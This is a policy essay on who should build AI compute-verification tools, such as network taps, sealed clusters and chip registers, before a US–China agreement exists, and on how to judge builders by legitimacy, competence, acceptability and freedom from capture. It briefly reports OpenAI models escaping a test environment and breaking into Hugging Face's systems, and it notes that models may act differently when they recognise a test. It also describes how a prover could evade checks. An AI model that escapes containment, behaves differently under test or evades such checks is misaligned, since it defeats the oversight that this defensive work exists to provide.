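# Who should build AI verification infrastructure before any agreement exists

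## What would have to be built, and why some want to start before an agreement

Verification means checking that a state or a company keeps to a rule, using evidence that the party being checked cannot easily fake. It is long established in nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites to compare the buildings with their declared designs and install tamper-evident cameras. Artificial intelligence (AI) has nothing comparable. If governments agree to limit or slow the development of the most capable AI models, they will want to check on one another. Some of the tools for that take years to develop, so someone would have to start before a treaty has established an inspectorate, a budget or rules. The builder of a part of the system is whoever designs, pays for and first runs it in that period, and who that should be is an open question.

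### What states might agree to, and why a promise would not be enough

AI companies train and run their largest models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips. Training creates or changes a model, while inference means running a finished model to answer requests. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026), by the Sheffield hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples of claims that a party to an agreement might have to prove: that a cluster does only inference and no training, that the model running on it has passed agreed tests, or that a training run uses the agreed code and data.

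Other proposals contain different rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing used in any training run and track chips to check compliance. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supposes a list of approved models, a blacklist of uses such as covert influence campaigns, and a requirement to keep a model's written reasoning understandable to its human supervisors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), adds limits on military models and a requirement to disclose every frontier model publicly.

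A bare promise to obey such rules is worth little among rivals. Each side may be better off if both hold back, but each does worst if it holds back alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term "prisoner's dilemma" to AI companies, and it also fits governments. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI work, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes the exchange to show how contested one-sided restraint is.

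Satellites may find a data centre, but they do not show a rival what its chips compute, and testing a company's public products would miss any model it kept private. Letting inspectors in is difficult too. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that states fear exposing weaknesses in their industrial and military systems, and companies fear losing the ideas that keep them ahead. A usable check therefore has to prove one narrow fact and reveal almost nothing else.

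### One claim, checked step by step

One claim that might need checking is that a cluster only runs finished, approved models and trains none. The party whose computing is examined is the prover, and the party that examines it is the verifier. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on the outline of a first product, which combines recording devices that fit into existing data centres with a sealed cluster that lets very little information out. Cankaya's more detailed MIRI draft describes how a check would work.

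1. The prover declares the work. It records which models ran on which chips, and which stretch of network traffic belongs to which request.
2. A network tap, sitting on the cables between the cluster and the outside world, takes a fingerprint of everything that passes. The fingerprint is a hash, a short string computed from the data. Change one character of the data and the hash changes, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
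3. The verifier receives the hashes and nothing more. The prover keeps the data. A splitter in the optical fibre also gives the prover a copy of whatever the tap sends out, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets left with them.
4. At some later date the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover must feed the matching data into the sealed cluster, and altered data will no longer match.
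5. The sealed cluster re-runs the declared model on the recorded request and compares the new answer with the recorded one. It then tests whether the model was on the approved list and whether the work was inference.
6. Each side has its own trusted computer in the sealed cluster. A result leaves only if the two computers agree, and in the ordinary case it consists of little more than the list of hashes that passed.

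A secret training run would be detectable from the cluster's traffic, because the new model is useful only if it leaves the cluster or answers someone's requests, and either would produce traffic that the declared work cannot explain. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a tap at the boundary prevents only the removal of results, not hidden computing inside the cluster. A prover could also smuggle data out in the timing of messages or in unused header fields, so the device they propose evens out the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers that both sides help generate.

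Checking a random sample of records takes less work than checking them all. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would find a false record about 96% of the time, and half as many would do so about 80% of the time. A cluster ten times as busy needs no more checks for the same chance of detection, although the same false fraction would hide more work.

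Re-running a model may not reproduce its output exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they handle at once. A prover could hide cheating within these differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) largely solves this problem for inference. A verifier can reproduce the output bit for bit if they know the chip type, the exact model and, with common software, the number of requests in each batch. Checking a sample of outputs this way takes only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however much inference the prover runs.

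How to interpret a mismatch is less settled. A prover who cannot produce data that matches a hash has failed outright. But if the re-run gives a different answer, the declaration may be false, or a component may have malfunctioned. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every bug as cheating, and that deterrence weakens if a cheater can blame every detection on a bug. Builders would have to run the equipment long enough to learn its ordinary errors, which is hard to do during a crisis.

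The location of the sealed cluster is as much a political choice as a technical one. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together, with neither able to read the other's data. This would also protect the verifier's tests. A test for knowledge of biological weapons contains such knowledge, and a prover who saw the questions in advance could prepare a model to pass them. Cankaya would instead put the sealed cluster inside the prover's own facility, so that confidential data never leave it, even in encrypted form. The two sides would have to agree on a host for the neutral site, while under Cankaya's proposal a government would have to admit a rival's equipment to its most valuable data centres.

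### The parts list

The worked example covers one claim at one declared site. A full system would need at least the following components:

- Methods and code, including the software that re-runs declared work and tests that catch data or programs written to fool the check.
- Devices such as network taps, power sensors and tamper-proof enclosures. For small margins of error, Baker and colleagues think every AI chip in a data centre may need a sensor or tap of its own, which means millions of them.
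- Secure sites: the neutral data centre or its equivalents, and places to try the equipment out.
- Chip records that follow AI chips from the factory to their destruction. Without them a state could do its forbidden work in a data centre that nobody has declared.
- Red teams, people whose job is to defeat the system before anyone relies on it.
- Trained inspectors who check wiring, guard equipment and pull random parts for examination. Cankaya suggests teams of mixed backgrounds, so that members keep watch on one another.
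- A governing body to decide who may issue a challenge, how many faults are tolerable and when a mismatch becomes an accusation.

The technical literature has much more on the devices than on the governing body. Baker and colleagues explicitly do not address which organisations should carry out the checks.

Their paper gives the fullest map of the techniques, which it sorts into six layers. Each layer is a family of similar methods that, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. That requires four jobs: confirming that the prover did the declared work, confirming that this work obeyed the rules, ruling out undeclared work in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. Using several layers gives each job a backup, which matters because a cheat will target whichever job is done worst.

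| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Functions inside AI chips log or certify what the chips do | Clearest view of the computing | Unsolved security problems; the verifier may distrust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declaration | Can fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
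| Analog sensors | Meters track power use and similar signals; secure chips test whether declared work accounts for them | Can fit existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate secure clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through narrow, confidential channels | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
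| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepts and cyber operations | May work without the other side's consent | Adversarial; third parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

The three layers that depend on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect the three technical layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done. The human layers work better when more people help develop a model, because each is a potential witness. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. But AI is taking over the work. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that by June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing the large majority of the code the company merged. With fewer people involved, verification must rely more on hardware that is not yet finished.

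### The case for starting early

The plainest reason to start before an agreement is lead time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed the known methods and found that the vast majority needed years of research before use. They listed mutually trusted data centres and the tracking of existing chips among those to begin early. Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort.

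Some parts would take much longer to build than others. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort could produce and install off-chip devices in as little as several months, whereas new on-chip mechanisms would need several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version of their tap in a few months, but it would need further work before two hostile governments would trust it. Cankaya lists large-scale manufacture as an open problem in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. The MIRI draft reports that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips.

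Governments can also agree to cooperate faster than engineers can build verification tools. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation. Leaders seeking an AI agreement after a comparable scare could use only the tools that already existed.

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no way to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support joint work between countries on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require. The letter had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz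 reprinted it the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it.

The letter came when it did partly because OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Even so, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The letter is good evidence of alarm near the top of the industry but weaker evidence about ordinary staff, since the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a tally that Mowshowitz reproduces.

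The letter leaves open who should build the tools. In its endorsement, OpenAI offered to contribute to work under US government leadership, alongside other laboratories and open-source developers. In June, the company had called for an international organisation with the power to slow development, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* recounts. A Chinese official would immediately see the difference between tools built under US leadership and tools built by an international body. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the company helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios, and the tools would sit in data centres like the ones OpenAI uses.

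### The case for waiting

Nobody yet knows which rules a treaty would contain, and a tool that suits one rule may be useless for another. Amodo concedes that some verification tools serve only one claim, and asks companies and governments to tell builders which claims matter most. Existing proposals already need different tools. The draft superintelligence agreement caps training compute, which leads to chip tracking. Cankaya believes that compute totals reveal too little for the rules he has in mind, and wants evidence that identifies every run of a model. A builder who guesses the rules wrong could spend years on a tool the treaty doesn't need. Even a perfectly verified limit might not achieve its purpose, since Baker and colleagues caution that a ceiling on training operations or on a test score may not keep harmful capabilities in check.

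Better verification tools may also fail to bring leaders closer to an agreement. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), Friedman responds to a published plan for a slowdown by the United States and China. He grants that both countries could fear the same catastrophe, but argues that they would still have to settle who keeps the technological lead, who inspects military-linked sites and how to divide the gains. Terms that attract one government are likely to repel the other. Harack and colleagues, who support early work, concede that AI computing will stay largely unverifiable without political will. If that will did appear, cruder methods might be enough. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access for inspectors can often replace missing technology.

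Building early also carries risks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraints could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Tools built before a treaty would not yet be subject to its safeguards, and early designs may become standards too soon.

These are strong reasons not to manufacture a million taps now, but much weaker reasons not to fund research, prototypes and trials. Those are cheap and would serve many possible rules, since a verifier first has to establish which models, data and code a cluster used. The appeal to inspectors also supports developing better tools, because a government needs far more political will to let foreigners walk through its most sensitive data centres than to hand over a stream of hashes. Better tools therefore make an agreement easier to accept, even if they cannot make governments want one. Harack and colleagues cite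 the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals and helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. That is a single case, and the two governments were already negotiating.

### A very small field, and five candidates

Very few people do this work. In August 2026, Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that about 15 engineers worldwide work on it full-time, on fewer than a dozen projects. He put total spending on technical research aimed at international coordination at under £15 million, and possibly as little as £5–10 million. Milton runs Amodo, which has a pilot under way, as does the startup Lucid Computing. Low figures suited his case, since he was urging the British government to invest and admits to "talking our own book". They are still plausible, because someone who hires in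 so small a field is likely to know most of the people in it, and Cankaya's research note on network taps contains an urgent appeal for more people.

At that scale, one new project with £10 million behind it could set the direction of the whole field. Five kinds of builder might take the lead:

- A provisional international secretariat, which governments would appoint to prepare the checking system before a treaty takes effect.
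- A coalition of like-minded states, which would pool money and test sites and invite others in later.
- National AI institutes and government laboratories, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which already test advanced models and can call on state security experts.
- Chipmakers and cloud providers, which design the chips and run many of the data centres that the equipment would monitor.
- Universities, nonprofits and small engineering firms, which have produced most of the published designs so far.

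## Four tests for choosing a builder

Each of the five candidates has strengths that another lacks, so a government choosing between them needs criteria it can state in advance. Four tests cover most of what can go wrong. Legitimacy is a body's accepted right to do the job, and technical competence is its ability to do it. Acceptability means a rival state would let the builder's tools run on its territory and believe the results. Capture means the builder comes to serve a funder, an industry, a host state or an intelligence service instead of its stated purpose.

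The choice of builder depends on more than competence, because legal, commercial or sovereignty problems could keep a working device out of a rival's data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves these problems aside and assesses only whether each mechanism is technically feasible.

### Legitimacy: who consented, who can object, who can dismiss

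*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe it has that right. A weaker version of this standard applies to a builder of verification infrastructure. The builder has no rules to enforce before an agreement exists, but its early design choices may bind states that had no part in them, because an inspectorate that inherits its equipment can check only what the equipment measures.

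Buchanan and Keohane presume that a legitimate body needs the continuing consent of democratic states. They reject the simpler view that state consent alone is enough, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and weak states often have little choice but to agree. A legitimate body should also respect basic human rights, deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and practise what it professes. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food, failed badly on the last point. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

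Buchanan and Keohane's standard fits an agreement between the United States and China awkwardly, because it gives special weight to the consent of democracies and nobody can check a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent. A builder could meet the standard and still be useless if Beijing rejected it, so acceptability needs its own test.

Legitimacy can come from procedure, meaning consent and fair rules, or from results. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. An early builder starts with little of either kind, since it has no treaty behind it and no record. It can earn the second kind through successful public trials. For the first, an outsider can ask:

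- Who consented? A good sign is a written mandate from governments outside the builder's own alliance, with an end date that forces them to renew it.
- Who can object? Accountability, for Buchanan and Keohane, requires standards, information about performance and a way to impose sanctions. Outsiders must also be able to challenge the standards themselves. A builder can publish its reasons for each major design choice, invite comments and answer them.
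- Who can remove the leadership? There should be a named body with that power, whose members the leaders did not appoint.

Outsiders may struggle to judge whether a builder is effective, but they can easily tell when it refuses to answer questions about its effectiveness. Buchanan and Keohane treat persistent refusal to release such information as grounds for presuming a body illegitimate.

### Competence: working equipment and failed attacks

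A builder needs many skills, even for a network tap. Network engineers have to capture the traffic without slowing it down, cryptographers have to design the fingerprints, and chip specialists have to look for hidden circuits. Machine-learning engineers have to re-run the declared work and explain why an answer differs. A list of qualified staff is weak evidence that they can do all this together, and working equipment in a real data centre is much better evidence.

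The tap designed by Cankaya and colleagues shows the difference. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. They point out that Google's network software has processed 37 gigabits per second on a single ordinary server, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem. But a builder needs access to large clusters to solve it and to learn how often healthy equipment produces a false alarm.

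The equipment must also withstand attacks by a state, and security certification is only limited evidence that it can. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a highly certified security component. An intelligence agency would have far more people and money. Security academics also told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products.

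A builder can show that it takes this seriously by letting someone else control the tests. Lucid Computing runs a trial site with racks of Nvidia H100 servers. A government-funded red team has technical authority over the test plan there and publishes its results, including failures. This description comes from Amodo, another firm in the same small field, but any outsider can check whether the published results include failures.

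A builder that is competent at one verification task may not be competent at another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can independently check against objective standards. No comparable method detects whether an AI system will cause harm. A builder that can prove which model ran on a cluster may therefore be no better than anyone else at proving that the model is safe.

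### Acceptability: can the rival take it apart?

In an agreement between two rivals, each will probably check the other. Uppsala University (2026) describes a dataset of treaties in which 95% of two-party agreements had the parties inspect each other directly, while 47.4% of agreements with more parties included institutional inspectors. If so, an American or Chinese device would have to satisfy the other country's engineers.

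Buchanan and Keohane borrow a comparison from economics that fits well here. A buyer who may not take a used car to an independent mechanic will assume that something is wrong with it. A state offered a closed device for its most valuable data centres has even more reason to do so. Three rights would answer the suspicion:

- To inspect the tool, the rival needs the complete design and permission to dismantle units that it picks at random.
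- To rebuild it, the rival needs to make a copy from parts it chooses and confirm that the copy behaves in the same way.
- To test it, the rival's own experts need to attack it without the builder in the room.

Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use identical devices, with designs that are open, as simple as possible and perhaps jointly developed. They would also let the prover oversee manufacture. Each side's right to rebuild the device itself may matter most. Decades of nuclear talks produced no chip that both Washington and Moscow trusted, but *If you can't trust then verify* notes that each side felt safe enough with its own. Cankaya and colleagues accordingly designed their tap so that each side relies only on processors it trusts.

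These rights are of little use to a state that has nobody to exercise them. Cankaya found that mainland China has essentially no treaty-oriented verification community. Unless Chinese state laboratories take up the work, a builder could publish everything and still receive no Chinese assessment. The most convincing sign of acceptability would be the rival's engineers finding a fault and the builder repairing it.

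### Four kinds of capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make capture more likely: fast technical change, an industry that knows more than its regulator, and concentrated resources. AI verification has all three. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that many interests besides industry might also sway a central AI regulator. Four kinds of capture matter for a builder of verification tools.

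| Captor | What goes wrong | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | The builder avoids findings that could cost it the next grant | One source supplies most of the budget and renews it year by year |
| Regulated industry | AI or chip companies steer the builder towards checks they already pass | Companies choose the measures, or review findings before publication |
| Host state | Law or pressure makes the builder favour the country it works in | The host vetoes foreign staff and visitors, or classifies parts of the design |
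| Intelligence service | An agency uses the equipment or the access to spy | Devices contain unexplained parts or collect more data than the check requires |

None of this requires bribery. Buchanan and Keohane describe the World Bank as highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. The builder's management doesn't have to know either, as when the United States spied through UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s.

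Most research on capture in AI concerns industry. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before the United States, Britain or the European Union enforced any rules on general-purpose AI. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

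Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, industry influence over academics in 10, and withholding or selectively releasing information in nine. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy, but they saw possible early signs of capture, including former congressional staff who now lobbied for AI companies, company-funded government posts, and academics who depended on companies for computing power. They feared weak or absent rules more than rules that would shut out competitors, which only three discussed. The sample was small, and the researchers found some interviewees through people they knew. The counts show what worried these experts, not how often each channel worked.

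Later work has partly supported their concerns. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The two most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and the evasion or contested interpretation of existing law. The first fits the earlier emphasis on agenda-setting. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their count depends on what journalists chose to report.

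Public comments look less dangerous as a channel for industry influence than some scholars had feared. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that such comments alone let industry capture regulators by controlling the information they receive. The finding does not extend to private meetings.

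The record on agenda-setting suggests watching who chooses the claims that a builder's tools will check. A company could steer a project towards claims it already satisfies without touching the hardware.

### Why an average misleads

Choosing the candidate with the highest average score on the four tests can be a mistake. The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 10, where 10 is best.

| | Legitimacy | Competence | Acceptability | Freedom from capture | Average |
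|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 7.00 |
| Builder B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.75 |

Builder A scores well above Builder B, but its equipment goes unused because the rival refuses to admit it. Builder B's device is cruder, but the rival would admit it, so it could do some verification.

Setting a minimum score for each test works better than multiplying the scores. Multiplication penalises a very low score, and here it puts B ahead by 1,080 to 729. But raising A's acceptability from 1 to 2 would double its product to 1,458 and put it ahead again, although a rival would probably still turn it away. With a minimum of 4, A is excluded until its acceptability reaches that level, however well it scores on the other tests.

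Buchanan and Keohane are more lenient with their own criteria, which they call "counting principles", meaning that the more of them a body satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. A body that fails one may still deserve support if the alternatives are bad enough. This leniency is sensible for legitimacy, because a builder with an imperfect mandate can still produce useful equipment and improve the mandate later. It does not work for acceptability, because neither skill nor fair procedure can compensate if the builder is refused access.

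### The minimum depends on the component

Builder A's score of 1 might rule it out for one component and barely matter for another. Suppose A writes open software for re-running declared AI work. A Chinese laboratory can read the code, compile it with its own tools and run it on its own machines. It can also write a second version from scratch and compare the outputs bit by bit. It then matters very little who wrote the first version. Openness also attracts scrutiny. One interviewee told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its red-teaming on open-source systems because they are much easier to study. But publishing the code gives no protection if no competent person reads it.

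With a sealed chip, a rival has to trust whoever designed and made it, and Chinese authorities already distrust American chips. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to check a chip's integrity from design through manufacture and found that no single technique gives sufficient protection. An attacker could plant a malicious circuit in a design bought from a supplier, alter the chemical doping of the silicon, or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package. According to Cankaya and colleagues, nobody can patch these flaws once the chips are in use. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

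Other components fall in between, and each puts most strain on a different test.

| Component | Can a rival check it after delivery? | Tests that need the highest minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Open software | Yes, by reading, rebuilding and running it | Competence |
| Network tap | Largely, if it can dismantle samples and build its own | Competence |
| Chip register | Partly, by tracing a random sample of chips | Freedom from capture |
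| Neutral data centre | Only by helping to guard it continuously | Legitimacy and acceptability |
| Sealed chip | Hardly at all | Acceptability and freedom from capture |

In general, the easier a tool is to inspect, the less its maker matters. A builder that scores poorly on acceptability can therefore improve its position by making the tool easier to inspect, or by publishing the design and letting the rival manufacture its own copies.

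### Do the scores hide a political choice?

Numbers can make a political decision look like a measurement. In the example above, each test carries a quarter of the weight. If acceptability carries more than 40% and the other three tests share the rest equally, Builder B has the higher average, so the result depends on a weight that somebody has to choose. The minimum of 4 is also a judgment. An American official and a Chinese official might give the same laboratory an 8 and a 2 for acceptability, and averaging them to 5 would hide the most important fact, which is that one side finds the laboratory hard to accept.

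Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had seen similar things happen in AI policy. One complained that companies used misleading measures of harm, and another said that technical framing could turn a political issue, in which many groups had a stake, into a matter for specialists. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to develop independent checks that do not expose trade secrets. But Dong calls it naive to think that verification can completely remove politics. Someone still has to decide where the red lines are and where the test data come from.

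The objection shows that a total score cannot determine who should be the builder, but the tests are still worth using, because governments that choose without them make the same political judgements and leave no record of their reasons. Scores can also rule out a candidate that falls below an agreed minimum and show where two judges disagree. If both judges publish their scores with the evidence for each, the builder can learn from a gap between an 8 and a 2 what to fix or whom to bring in. The acceptability score, though, should come from the rival government or, failing that, from what its officials have said and done, since a builder's friends are poor judges of what its rivals will accept.

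## What Washington and Beijing have said they would accept

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have said publicly what kind of AI verification it would accept. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but the published terms do not mention inspections, monitoring or equipment.

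The evidence on whether Washington or Beijing would accept a builder's verification tools is indirect, and some of it is weak. A minister's remarks reflect policy more closely than a post by state television, which a government can disown. Statements by scholars and think tanks do not commit either government.

### The official record

The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, mainly because it was run by general diplomats and White House staff who lacked technical capacity and authority over AI models. At the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi agreed to begin a new dialogue.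 Beijing announced it as a formal result, but Washington had not issued a matching statement when Asia Society published its briefing.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. On 8 September he rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) says this could mean that Chinese cooperation might change the American position, or that the position would stay the same whatever China did. Verification could help only in the first case, by giving Washington evidence that China had paused. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) provides some support for the second, reporting Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

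Before the Washington summit, Bessent discussed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that might affect national security. He called moving "from opaque to more transparency" very important, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). An incident earlier in the year suggests why such a system might be useful. TechSpot, citing unnamed sources, reports that American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship after a chatbot's false answer was included in an intelligence report.

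Both governments confirmed the plan on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements, which are almost identical. Both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by or in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council used "AI".

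The channel falls well short of verification because it depends on each government reporting its own accidents, and verification is needed when a government has a reason to keep quiet. Still, an office that handled the alerts could become a builder's first official contact in each capital. Nobody had named such an office by mid-November, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

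Washington has come closest to discussing verification on 10 November, when Bessent spoke in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Each government would learn how the other tests its models, but not whether it had run the tests. A builder offering shared test methods would fit this agenda more easily than one asking to install network taps.

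In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). This White House would oppose a builder that presented itself as the start of a world regulator. Trump's objection to global rules does not necessarily extend to a limited arrangement between two countries, but he has also called AI safety concerns a hoax.

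On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It would also be very hard to verify with the tools now in development. Records from a data centre might prove which model recommended a strike, but not that an officer had thought about the recommendation before approving it.

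### Two conditions from Chinese state television

China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, gave the clearest Chinese conditions in a post around the start of September. The post attacked Anthropic and set out two principles for the coming talks. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the post in translation and writes that observers widely took it as a signal of Beijing's terms. No Chinese negotiator has publicly adopted the principles as demands.

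CCTV first wanted the talks to distinguish a genuine security threat from "what is merely technological competition". A builder could respond by limiting its tools to dangers that both governments recognise, such as AI-assisted attacks on power grids or help with biological weapons. It would also need to stay separate from American controls on chip exports. This is difficult for a chip register, because a list of every advanced chip's location would help an export-control officer as much as an arms inspector. Beijing would have reason to refuse even an accurate register if the officials who enforce those controls ran it.

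The second condition was that the United States first prove that any rules bind its own companies. CCTV asked whether Washington should investigate those companies, publish the purposes and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and submit them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict model releases. The practical response for a builder is to install the equipment in American data centres first and publish the results, including violations and false alarms. The auditor could not be an American AI company or one of its contractors.

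The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets most of this condition. It cites investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028. That seems too generous, because the audits are more than a year away and the federal government has kept its voluntary framework for testing advanced models secret, even though the condition calls for published rules. The think tank itself wants the framework released. Until it is, a Chinese official could reasonably say the condition is still unmet.

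The think tank also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Joint testing would rule out a builder that let Chinese engineers in only as observers. But either government could use the distinction between security and competition to reject an unwelcome check, by classifying it as competition. Chinese sources define losing control of AI in several ways, as Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted, so even the most obvious shared danger has no agreed definition yet.

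### What two Tsinghua scholars would want

Dong Ting, the Tsinghua University scholar who argues for proof over promises, objects in the August article that American institutions largely write the standards for judging American models, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" can shield favoured companies. In Beijing's view, an evaluation system based on closed American models cannot be separated from the interests of the companies that own them. Dong also describes Washington's complaint that an open pledge of safety offers little reassurance if no outsider can check it.

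Dong would start cooperation before trust is rebuilt, the reverse of the order many diplomats prefer. Cold War negotiators also cooperated first, using seismic monitoring, satellite pictures and inspections. The AI equivalents would be tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could prove to an outsider that an event took place without revealing the model's data or its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). An American article in Lawfare makes much the same technical case.

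Three of Dong's requirements bear directly on the choice of builder:

- Third parties must be able to repeat the safety tests, so a builder cannot rely on a secret method or on equipment that only it owns.
- Rivals must design the checks jointly. A finished American device with a Chinese translation of the manual would not qualify.
- Checking must be continuous and independent, because developers update models quickly and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Someone would have to operate the system for years after building it.

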